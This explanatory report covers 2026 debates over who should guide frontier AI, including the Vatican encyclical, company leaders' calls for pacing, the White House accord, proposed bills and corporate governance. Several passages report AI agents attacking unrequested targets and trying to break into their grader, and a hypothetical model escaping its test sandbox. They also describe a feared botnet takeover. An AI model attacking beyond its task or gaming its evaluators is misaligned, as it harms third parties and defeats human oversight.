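# Calls for AI to be guided from outside the technology companies

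## Who steers AI now, and what guidance from outside could mean

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on artificial intelligence, in the New Synod Hall at the Vatican. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope, often addressed to everyone and not only to Catholics. Leo was the first pope to present one in person (National Catholic Reporter, 2026). Christopher Olah, a 33-year-old atheist and a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, sat among the cardinals and theologians who spoke beside him. Olah's presence had caused some controversy beforehand, according to National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*. Olah asked people outside the AI companies to act as the companies' critics. Leo thanked him and accepted an invitation to "walk together" in the Church's name.

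Leo XIV had signed the letter on 15 May to mark the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on the situation of factory workers. Catholic social teaching, the Church's teaching on economy and society, is usually dated from that encyclical. In his address, which appears in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the pope described AI as a transformation "of similar magnitude" to the industrial one, with perhaps greater consequences.

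The Vatican event is part of a wider argument about who should guide AI. During 2026, several heads of AI companies, members of the US Congress from both parties and campaign groups also said that the firms building the most powerful systems should not steer the technology alone. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Those calling for outside guidance disagree on who else should have a say and how much power to give them. Their proposals all fall under "outside guidance", which here means any influence on a company's AI decisions by people who do not own, run or work for the company, from a letter of advice to a legal veto.

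### The companies and the decisions at issue

A frontier AI company, or frontier lab, is one of the few firms that build the most capable general AI models. A model is a program that acquires its abilities by training on very large amounts of text and other data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. It is general if it can do tasks as different as writing code, drafting a contract and answering a question about medicine. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples of frontier companies, and Meta and xAI also build such models.

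Because "most capable" is too vague for a law, lawmakers have tended to set thresholds based on the amount of computing used to train a model. Both the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives and a Utah bill that died in the state senate this year set the threshold at 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and a machine performing a billion billion of them every second would need a little over three years to reach 10^26. Training compute is only a proxy for what the finished model can do. The Utah bill also took developers' size into account, placing the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year.

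The argument over guidance concerns five decisions that these companies make.

1. Whether to train a stronger model. Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, and the company chooses when to start. Anthropic recently put off pre-training its next model for six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*. No law required it to.

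2. What values to give the model. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, to put some people's instructions above others', and to take a certain tone. In the remarks that Anthropic (2026) published, Olah called this a matter of "what character we choose", and said that it belonged to the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large more clearly than to computer science.

3. When to release it. A company can hold a finished model back, sell it to the public at once, or put it to work on its own premises first. A model can therefore have effects before its release date.

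4. Who gets access. Between secrecy and public sale lies a middle course, in which the company picks its users. Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with unusual skill in cybersecurity, to a handful of partners under the name Project Glasswing, and OpenAI runs a similar consortium called Daybreak.

5. Who gains. The money goes first to the company and its investors: a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported. OpenAI describes its own approach as distributing the benefits "as widely as possible". Olah told the Vatican audience that the world has no mechanism for sharing the gains with countries that do not build AI.

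The companies initially make all five decisions, but since June 2026 the US government has repeatedly intervened in release and access. That month President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. His administration also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from the public, and asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

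In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. No federal statute requires an American company to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, but the company may still be unable to release one without the government's agreement.

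### Four strengths of outside guidance

Four degrees of outside power over a decision recur in the proposals of 2026: advice, scrutiny, veto and ownership. To see how they differ, suppose a company called Calder has finished training a model and plans to release it on 1 March. Calder's own tests show that the model finds security holes in hospital software far faster than any earlier model, which could help hospitals repair their systems or criminals break into them.

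Advice leaves the whole decision with the company. Calder invites a nurses' union official, a theologian and a security researcher to discuss the release, and shows them a summary of its tests. They recommend that hospitals get the model three months before anyone else. Calder can follow the recommendation, or release the model on 1 March without giving a reason. It also chose the advisers and the material they saw. Their influence depends on persuading Calder's managers, or on being free to speak in public and having an audience that Calder cares about.

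Scrutiny is a right to see and to question. An independent evaluator, a body outside the company that tests its models or checks its safety claims, now has a right to examine Calder's model before release. Calder must let the evaluator's staff test the model, hand over its test records and answer questions by a fixed date. If the staff discover that the model twice escaped Calder's sealed test environment and that Calder's summary left this out, Calder must explain the omission, but it can still release the model on 1 March. If the evaluator may publish its findings, hospitals and newspapers will learn of the omission too.

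It matters a good deal whether a right to scrutinize an AI company comes from law or from the company's own consent. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. Its chief executive has proposed this step for the whole industry, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will bring in external auditors. In both cases the company agreed to be examined, and in the second it also hires the examiner. If Calder's evaluator worked on these terms, Calder could send it away without breaking a safety law.

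A veto is a right to stop the company, and it comes in two designs. Under prior approval, Calder must submit an application with its evidence and cannot release the model on 1 March unless the authority has approved it. The authority might refuse until the model reliably declines to attack hospital systems, or allow sales to hospitals only. Under a power to halt, Calder may release the model on 1 March but must withdraw it if the authority so orders. If the authority is slow or understaffed, prior approval can delay a harmless model, while a power to halt can leave a dangerous one in use. Both designs have sponsors in Congress. Neither lets the authority make Calder do something new, such as building a special version for hospitals or lowering its price.

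Oversight usually means both scrutiny and veto. It gives someone the right to inspect, to demand reasons and, in its strongest form, to stop something.

Ownership means that former outsiders hold all or part of the company and vote on what it does. If a public fund held most of the votes in Calder and appointed most of its directors, the board could move the release to June, give public hospitals the model free, cancel the next training run and decide where the profits go. Calder's managers would have to carry out these decisions, and the fund would not need to show that the model was dangerous. If the fund appointed only two of nine directors, they would see the board's papers and vote, but the other seven could outvote them. A fund that depends partly on Calder's revenue also has a reason to want the model on sale, which the nurses' union official and the evaluator did not have.

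Some proposals fall between these degrees. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, has published a framework that would require AI companies to hold a public charter that must be approved again every ten years, and to reserve board seats for a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Outsiders would get board votes without owning shares, and the company itself, as well as its products, would be subject to a veto. The framework has not yet been introduced as a bill, and it does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out.

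### Who might do the guiding

There are three main candidates for guiding AI from outside the companies. Governments can make rules for every company in their territory and enforce them with fines, court orders and prosecutions. Citizens and civil society (unions, charities, universities, campaign groups and other associations outside government and business) can speak for the people who will live with the results. Religious bodies can bring long traditions of thought about what a good human life is. The pope offered this at the Vatican, while saying that the Church does "not possess technical answers".

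Opponents of all three argue that the companies should lead, because they understand the technology best and because customers, competitors and ordinary law already give them reason to be careful.

Much of the disagreement is about legitimacy, the right to make a decision for others, which is different from the skill to make it well. A surgeon may know better than the patient which operation will work but still needs the patient's consent. Similarly, Calder's engineers may be the best judges of what their model can do, but that does not settle whether they have the right to decide what risk the patients of a thousand hospitals should run. An elected legislature can have the right without the skill, as when it writes a rule for a technology it has misunderstood. A proposal for outside guidance therefore has to show that the outsiders have both the right to decide and the skill to decide well,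 with separate evidence for each.

### The year 2026 in outline

- 25 May. Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*.

- July. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Other bills followed, many of them in response to an incident that summer in which AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face.

- 12 September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace in improving AI's capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Two days later Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

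- 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is voluntary. The companies undertook to run internal controls, to have an internal team check them, to bring in an external auditor and to put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process, as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out.

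- 3 November. Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they take over in January 2027. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by the count of Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

- 30 November. Company heads called for limits again, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined principles for legislation. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves, for example by shutting out smaller rivals.

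- 3 December. The companies in the White House accord agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first review by their board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

- 4 December. Congress had three major frontier AI proposals before it and had passed none of them: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Lawmakers had not settled which of the core ideas should go into a final law, or whether federal rules should override those of the states, the Associated Press reported the same day.

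## Why some people inside AI companies want outside checks

When Christopher Olah asked his Vatican audience for critics, he gave two separate reasons, one about motives and one about expertise.

In *Address by Christopher Olah*, Olah (2026) said that every frontier lab, including Anthropic, works under pressures that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". Labs have to stay commercially viable and keep up with the front of research, and they face geopolitical pressure and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". Olah believes that many people in the labs want to do right, but he said "we will always be influenced by those incentives". He concluded that the technology needs people outside those incentives who want it to go well, watch it closely and are willing to say hard things.

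The argument about expertise would hold even if the labs had no bad incentives. Engineers understand an airplane because they designed every part, but developers grow a model from an enormous body of human writing, and even the people who train it find the result partly mysterious. Choosing a model's character is therefore only partly a matter for computer scientists. Olah named three questions on which he wanted the Church's help: how to share AI's gains with the global poor if it displaces labour on a very large scale, what human flourishing looks like once AI models are widespread, and what the models themselves are. The team he leads, which studies the inner workings of models, has found internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and he said he did not know what that means.

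ARY News' *Anthropic's Olah says AI must be guided from outside Big Tech* described a stronger request than Olah made, saying he was "urging greater oversight" from religious leaders, governments and civil society. His speech doesn't contain the words "oversight", "regulation" or "law". He asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing" and for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". Such critics need enough access to be informed, and they can give advice but cannot stop a release. The headline has some basis, since Olah also wanted governments and others "to push events in a better direction", but he didn't say what power they should have.

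His chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been blunter, saying that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". Wagman (2026) quoted this statement alongside the speech in an opinion piece five days later. Amodei had also said that AI leaders, himself included, should not be the ones to decide the technology's future.

### From critics to limits

Over the next six months, insiders made more specific requests and became most concerned about time. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

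In late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Olah and Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

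CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down, which went further than the letter's text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* more accurately described a request for the ability to slow down if needed. This narrower request probably explains why so many people signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, pointed out that people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he considered a planned approach better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools for slowing AI should take, and hoped they would not become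 excessive. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the ability to slow AI down, but much weaker evidence that they agree on when to use it.

By 12 September Amodei wanted to use it. His first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI. He wrote that it had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. His second reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better at behaving as people intend, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about these dangers from such weak models,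 but that an extra year or two would now allow useful research.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would let in outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Amodei warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman replied that the labs could start without new legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

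On 30 November both companies called for limits that no single firm could set. Amodei asked for a federal statute, including a government power to block training. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They also proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the first would depend on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

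Amodei wanted a law, a stronger request than the shared standards Altman and Brockman wanted. The two wrote that society must answer the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they named no legislature, regulator or penalty.

### What the companies did alone

Neither company waited for others before acting. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks, from November to January. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), the company mainly wanted time to improve alignment and to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that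 dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were to follow.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Brockman said the company also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

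These were real sacrifices. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the companies did much less than they recommend for everyone. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research to improve later ones, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that Anthropic had invited in, estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Both companies had also kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace, according to a Washington Post report cited in ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Inc. Russia, citing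 The Information, reported that Altman told staff in October that OpenAI could not currently risk losing ground to its rivals, which is the pressure Olah had described.

Amodei welcomed the voluntary White House accord, but argued that a single company backing out of its commitments is enough to put the public at risk, because the harm could spread beyond that company's customers. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, in a passage that VandeHei and Allen quoted. Altman and Brockman had a slightly different complaint, that OpenAI was making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

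### The race as a payoff table

A small example shows why that difference matters. Suppose Calder has one rival, Brandt, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to slow its training or speed it up. The invented numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to each company, with Calder's number first.

| | Brandt slows down | Brandt speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Calder slows down | 10, 10 | 0, 9 |
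| Calder speeds up | 9, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both companies like it best when both slow down. If Calder were certain what Brandt would do, it would do the same, because it gets 10 rather than 9 by slowing down when Brandt does, and 4 rather than 0 by speeding up when Brandt does.

Calder may speed up if it is unsure what Brandt will do. If it sees a 75% chance that Brandt will slow down, slowing down is worth 7.5 on average (75% of 10) and speeding up is worth 7.75 (75% of 9 plus 25% of 4), so Calder speeds up. Slowing down is the better choice only if the chance that Brandt will do the same is more than 80%. Brandt reasons the same way, and also knows that Calder may be nervous. Both companies can end up racing and getting 4 each, though both wanted to slow down and get 10.

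With these payoffs, if evaluators could reliably show each company that the other had slowed down, neither would have a reason to speed up. Altman and Brockman describe this situation.

If a company that races ahead alone gets 12 instead of 9, Calder does better by speeding up whatever Brandt does, since 12 is more than 10 and 4 is more than 0. Brandt's promise, even a verified one, no longer helps, because Calder would take advantage of it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is where Amodei's argument for law is strongest. If the law imposes a penalty of 5 on any company that speeds up, the 12 becomes 7 and the 4 becomes -1, and slowing down is the better choice in both columns. The penalty would also work with the first set of payoffs, so someone unsure which set is true has a reason to prefer law, provided that the authorities can detect who is speeding up.

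More rivals make voluntary restraint harder. If Calder had four competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance of all four keeping it would be 66%, below the 80% that Calder needs in the first table.

The example is simplified in that Calder and Brandt choose only once, whereas real companies can slow down by a few weeks, see who follows and choose again. In the table, a cautious company also gets nothing if its rival races. Amodei thinks this is too pessimistic, and calls the alternative a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If caution attracts staff and customers, the cautious company's payoff should be higher than 0. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its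 delay, but that is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* described the rise as a rebound from a slide the week before.

Some companies may not want a joint slowdown. According to Inc. Russia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose the kind of regulation behind a standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up. An American penalty also would not reach Brandt if it were Chinese. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered the September proposal with "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". In response, Amodei proposes blocking exports of advanced chips to China, so that American companies have a longer lead and can use the extra time to be cautious.

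### Whether bad incentives are a reason to trust outsiders

If Olah is right about the labs, it follows fairly easily that they should listen to critics, because a critic can be useful without being wiser than the lab, and the lab can ignore bad advice. Giving outsiders a veto is harder to justify. Either their decisions would have to be better on the whole, even after accounting for their own incentives, or they would need a right to decide whether or not their decisions were better.

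Outsiders have incentives too. Elected officials want to win elections and beat rival countries, campaigners need attention and donations, and an evaluator that the company pays may want to be hired again. If pressure distorts judgment, it distorts theirs as well. The argument for outside checks still holds because outsiders' pressures can differ from a company's. An evaluator whose income does not depend on a release has no financial reason to overlook a problem that the company would like to overlook. The choice of outsider therefore matters. A government racing against China may be able to check a company's greed but do little about its fear of falling behind China, because the government shares that fear. Olah spoke of people "outside those incentives" and did not claim that anyone is free of all incentives.

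The same suspicion applies to the insiders who ask for checks. Olah held about 243 million Anthropic shares, including some stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the closing price on 30 November, they would have been worth up to about $26 billion. Some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing ahead of the share sale. An admission that one's own company has bad incentives still deserves some weight, but a company risks much less by asking for critics than by asking for a regulator. Amodei made the riskier request by asking for law. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

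### Checks built into the companies

Another possible answer to bad incentives is to put someone who doesn't have them in charge of the board. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but it could not make the decision last when staff and investors the company needed opposed it.

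In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control while the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its mission as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still has that control. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by critics of the company, so they have to supervise themselves. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September, about six weeks before a deadline that OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general. The Foundation is also a large shareholder in the business, so it has a financial interest in the success of the company it is supposed to restrain. With $167 billion, it is now the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York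 Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

Anthropic's design avoids that conflict. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board through a single special share with no economic value, and the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, the trustees in October were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Richard Fontaine of a security think tank and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. Such a move weakens the separation the trust depends on, because a trustee who may later want a job at the company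 has a reason to stay on good terms with management.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and has to work through the directors it appoints. It chooses four of the seven directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), one of those four seats had been vacant since May as of early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei, as chief executive, entitled to break a tie. The trust formally controlled the board, but at that point it could not have outvoted him.

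Since the share sale in November, the seven founders have held 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules also exempt Anthropic from needing an independent nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The founders and the trust together can therefore resist investors who want faster growth, the commercial pressure that Olah listed first, but they are less able to resist the founders' own ambition.

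The public also has little way to judge the trust. The trustees elect their own successors, and the agreement that governs them was not public in October, according to loops. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the trust opaque but reported that it can stop company decisions.

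## The case for leaving AI to companies, competition and existing law

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, responded the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. If Anthropic and OpenAI found their unreleased models frightening, he wrote, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) printed the post in full. The post contains much of the case against outside control: the companies set the pace, customers punish bad products, and the law already makes a company pay for damage it causes.

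### What the builders know

Sacks told CBS News in September that AI companies, not regulators, bear the main responsibility for making AI safe. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. The people who trained a model have its records and test results and can change it within days, while a regulator starts with less information and moves more slowly.

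Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, offers the best evidence for this view. In June 2026, out of government and about to join OpenAI, he described in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* how officials had begun deciding which models the public could use. He wrote that nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to do to win approval. The administration had hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run its model-testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and fired him within days.

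Ball also argues that developers learn how to make models safe by seeing how people use them: "You cannot purely think your way to safety." Anthropic released its Fable model with very tight restrictions, and he thinks the company could have improved them quickly by watching how large numbers of people used it. Delaying a release is also expensive, because a company earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up.

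The Hugging Face incident supports half of the argument, that companies can correct mistakes faster than regulators. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, tightened its sealed test environments and began monitoring its models' written reasoning more closely. A regulator would probably have taken longer. But OpenAI's superior knowledge had not stopped its agents from breaking into another company, and correcting mistakes quickly is enough only if the first one is small.

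The developers' knowledge is also private. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by people who promote independent audits, points out that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to tell it. Developers are the best people to fix a model, but that doesn't mean nobody else should look at it. Ball agrees, and asks how anyone would know whether the labs follow their own safety plans.

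### Rivals as a check

*David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (Axios, 2025) summarises an August 2025 post in which Sacks called the AI market "Goldilocks". He wrote that five major American companies were competing hard, that none had all the power, and that open (or open-weight) models, which anybody can download and run, offered 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost. On this view, every company has a reason to be reliable because a business whose AI agent behaves unpredictably can switch to another company's, whereas a regulator's mistake can affect everyone at once.

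Sacks adds that regulatory capture would weaken this check. He relies on the economist George Stigler, who argued that an industry has concentrated interests and the money to pursue them, while the public is scattered and poorly organised. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, and says the board never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years.

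Compliance costs can have the same effect without any lobbying. Suppose an audit costs $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of Calder's revenue if Calder earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million.

Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones, and many of the rules it has supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget. These exemptions deal with the cost of audits, but not with the worry about who writes them. According to Yicai's *分散还是集中？* (2026), Sacks replied that Anthropic had hired several senior Biden officials and built a network of like-minded organisations to promote its preferred rules.

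Kahn also counters that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the comparison is weak evidence that new companies could enter a regulated AI market.

Competition restrains companies when customers can see a fault and suffer from it. Sacks is probably right that after the Hugging Face attack it became good business to trade some raw power for predictability. Competition restrains companies much less when the harm falls on strangers, because buyers have little reason to pay extra to protect them. Calder and Brandt, the rivals in the earlier payoff table, could both end up racing even though both wanted to slow down.

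In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the core pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for handling increasingly dangerous models. Frontier Voices' *Competition*, a page on an anonymous website, presents this as a commitment weakening under competitive pressure. The timing alone does not prove that rivals were the cause. The staff letter on pacing is better evidence of such pressure, because its signers described it from inside.

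Sacks has also changed his description of the market. By September 2026 he was saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly" and noting their claim that their lead was widening. He needed this to show that the two could slow down without anyone's help. Yet in July a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, had beaten models from both companies in blind coding tests at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Slowing down alone is risky if rivals are that close, and rivals are not much of a check if they are far behind. Both of Sacks's arguments may work if the gap is somewhere in between, but he has not shown that it is.

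Following his advice might also break antitrust law. He told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and in the same post accused them of wanting to form a cartel. Amodei had warned that the law might not allow such an agreement.

Some people would make rivals check one another more directly. Elon Musk proposed in July that competing labs review each other's frontier models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them, though they also have a motive to exaggerate. The technologist Ramez Naam wants developers to use each other's AIs for this work. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), he says he would reconsider his preference for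 many competing AIs if he believed that one model could pose a material risk of extinction. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is about whether one model could pose such a risk, because a rival's good model offers little protection if a single bad one can do irreparable damage.

### Who would hold the power instead

Sacks responded to *Magnifica Humanitas* by asking what would stop governments that gained sweeping safety powers over AI from using them to silence and spy on their own people. He called this "the real alignment problem" and cited Orwell's *1984*, according to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group. One of the group's officers pointed to the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies as a precedent.

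Company heads have made similar arguments. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that treating an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path seems dangerous, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is 'Dangerous'*. In August Sam Altman said trading liberty for safety had always been "a long-term net loss", according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). By the end of November he was asking for shared limits on superintelligence, so he evidently thinks some restrictions are worthwhile.

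A power to check whether Calder's model can break into hospital systems is much narrower than a power to approve what it tells people about politics. The harder problem is that even a narrow power can give an official wider leverage. An official who can delay a release worth billions can ask for unrelated favours, and the company may quietly grant them. That is a good reason for published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal to a court. Amodei makes a similar point when he compares fair procedures to formal courts, which can be rigid but protect weak people better than vigilante justice.

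The events of 2026 also suggest that the government can intervene without a statute. Sacks was reportedly a leading voice urging Trump not to sign an executive order on AI in May. According to Koonin, the weaker order that Trump signed in June barred any reading of it as authorizing mandatory licensing. That same month, the administration still forced two Anthropic models off the public market. A company under unpublished, informal control has less protection than one under a law it can read and challenge, so the Orwell argument applies at least as strongly to the present arrangement as to a limited statute.

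### Whether size is a fault

In *The Vatican's "AI Monopolies" Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects to the pope's phrase "the new monopolies of AI" and argues that monopolies are hard to find at any level of the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek grew despite competition from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete in cloud computing with IBM and Oracle, and Amazon and AMD are preparing to challenge Nvidia in chips.

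Where a few firms do dominate, ITIF thinks there may be good reasons. Large cloud providers have lower unit costs, and a chip maker has to recover very large research spending. ITIF adds that larger firms often achieve productivity and wage gains that smaller competitors struggle to match. The Catholic principle of subsidiarity holds that higher authorities should leave to smaller communities what those communities can do themselves, and ITIF reads this as a limit on the state more than on business.

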